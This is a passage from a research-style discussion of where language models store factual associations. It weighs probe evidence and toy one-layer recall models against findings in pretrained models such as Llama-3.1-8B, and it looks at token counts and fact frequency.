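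These results fit a process in which the model first adds information about the subject to its vector and then selects an answer. A separate linear map can extract the answer from that vector for each relation, and an attention head's value-output matrix is also a linear map. A head could therefore extract a capital from the vector at "France" much as a probe does, without storing the capital.

However, the probes show only a correlation. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can't show whether an MLP or an attention head put it there. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the vectors in their toy models and checked that the answers changed too, but they did not do this in the pretrained models, and they describe that evidence as correlational. Popovič and Färber warn that analysing their classifiers explains the classifiers' decisions, not the language model's computation.

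The layer where a probe works best is also a poor guide to where the model retrieves the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for people worked best at layer 28 of 32. But *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* found that the same model can answer correctly without further changes to the subject's vector after about layer 5, on average.

Later layers might change the answer into a form closer to the output words, which is the form this probe detects. They might also retrieve the fact again. The same researchers searched for alternative routes through Llama's later layers and found routes that ended at layer 14 on average. It is unclear whether the model uses these routes when nobody interferes with it.

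### How the toy assumptions could cause the mismatch

The toy recall task relies on several assumptions that don't hold for language models. Nobody seems to have relaxed them one at a time and tracked where the model stores facts, so most of the effects described here are inferences.

The toy model's single layer is enough to explain the reversed order. Attention runs before the MLP, and no later attention head can read what the MLP writes at "France". The model therefore cannot look up the answer first and move it afterwards, however it is trained. Two layers would allow both orders. A deeper model would probably do at least some of the lookup at the subject, since many later words can then use the result.

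Unlike single-token names, names of several tokens require early attention layers to combine the tokens. Interventions can therefore make these layers look important even if they store no answers. Names of several tokens should also favour storage in MLPs, which can respond to a combination of words.

Some evidence suggests that the number of tokens in a name affects how models recall facts. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model of template sentences, linear maps recovered 71 per cent of answers from the input embeddings when each word was a token, but over 97 per cent in a similar experiment that gave each name a single token. Single-token names seem to make it easier to store facts in the embeddings. When Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects in pretrained models, restoring vectors at the word right after the subject had a larger effect than before. They suggest that a short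 name gives the model too few positions to gather information, so it continues at the next word.

Real facts are easier to compress than the random facts in toy tasks, because one real fact often helps to predict another. A building in Paris is also in France, and a player in the NBA plays basketball. A pretrained model should therefore need fewer weights per fact than the toy task suggests. Attention might also store more of these broad patterns, since one simple map can serve many subjects, while MLPs store the exceptions. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that wrote related facts together, including one that extracted countries along with their cities and currencies, but this doesn't show that the heads' weights stored those facts.

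**Disjoint answers.** Fixed votes can tie when relations share answers, so fewer facts in ordinary text probably rely on votes alone. A model could instead use an MLP that receives both the subject and relation words, or a head whose attention depends on the relation.

To prove that a model learns the relations' votes first, Nichani and colleagues assume that all facts are equally common, though their storage theorems don't require this. In ordinary text, "France" may be more common than many relations, so a model could learn its votes early as well.

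Frequency also affects which facts a small model keeps. Suppose the x-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that a memory of B bits then has an average loss of at least a constant times B^(1−α). If α is 2, doubling the memory halves this minimum. An MLP memory can come close to the minimum by storing only the most common facts.

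The bound applies to any kind of memory, so it doesn't favour attention or MLPs, but learning speed might favour one over the other. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, models without MLPs stored clearly less per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, but not after 1,000. If the same holds for ordinary text, rare facts should depend more on MLPs than common ones. Tests that include only facts a model recalls correctly would tend to miss this difference, because they leave out many rare facts.
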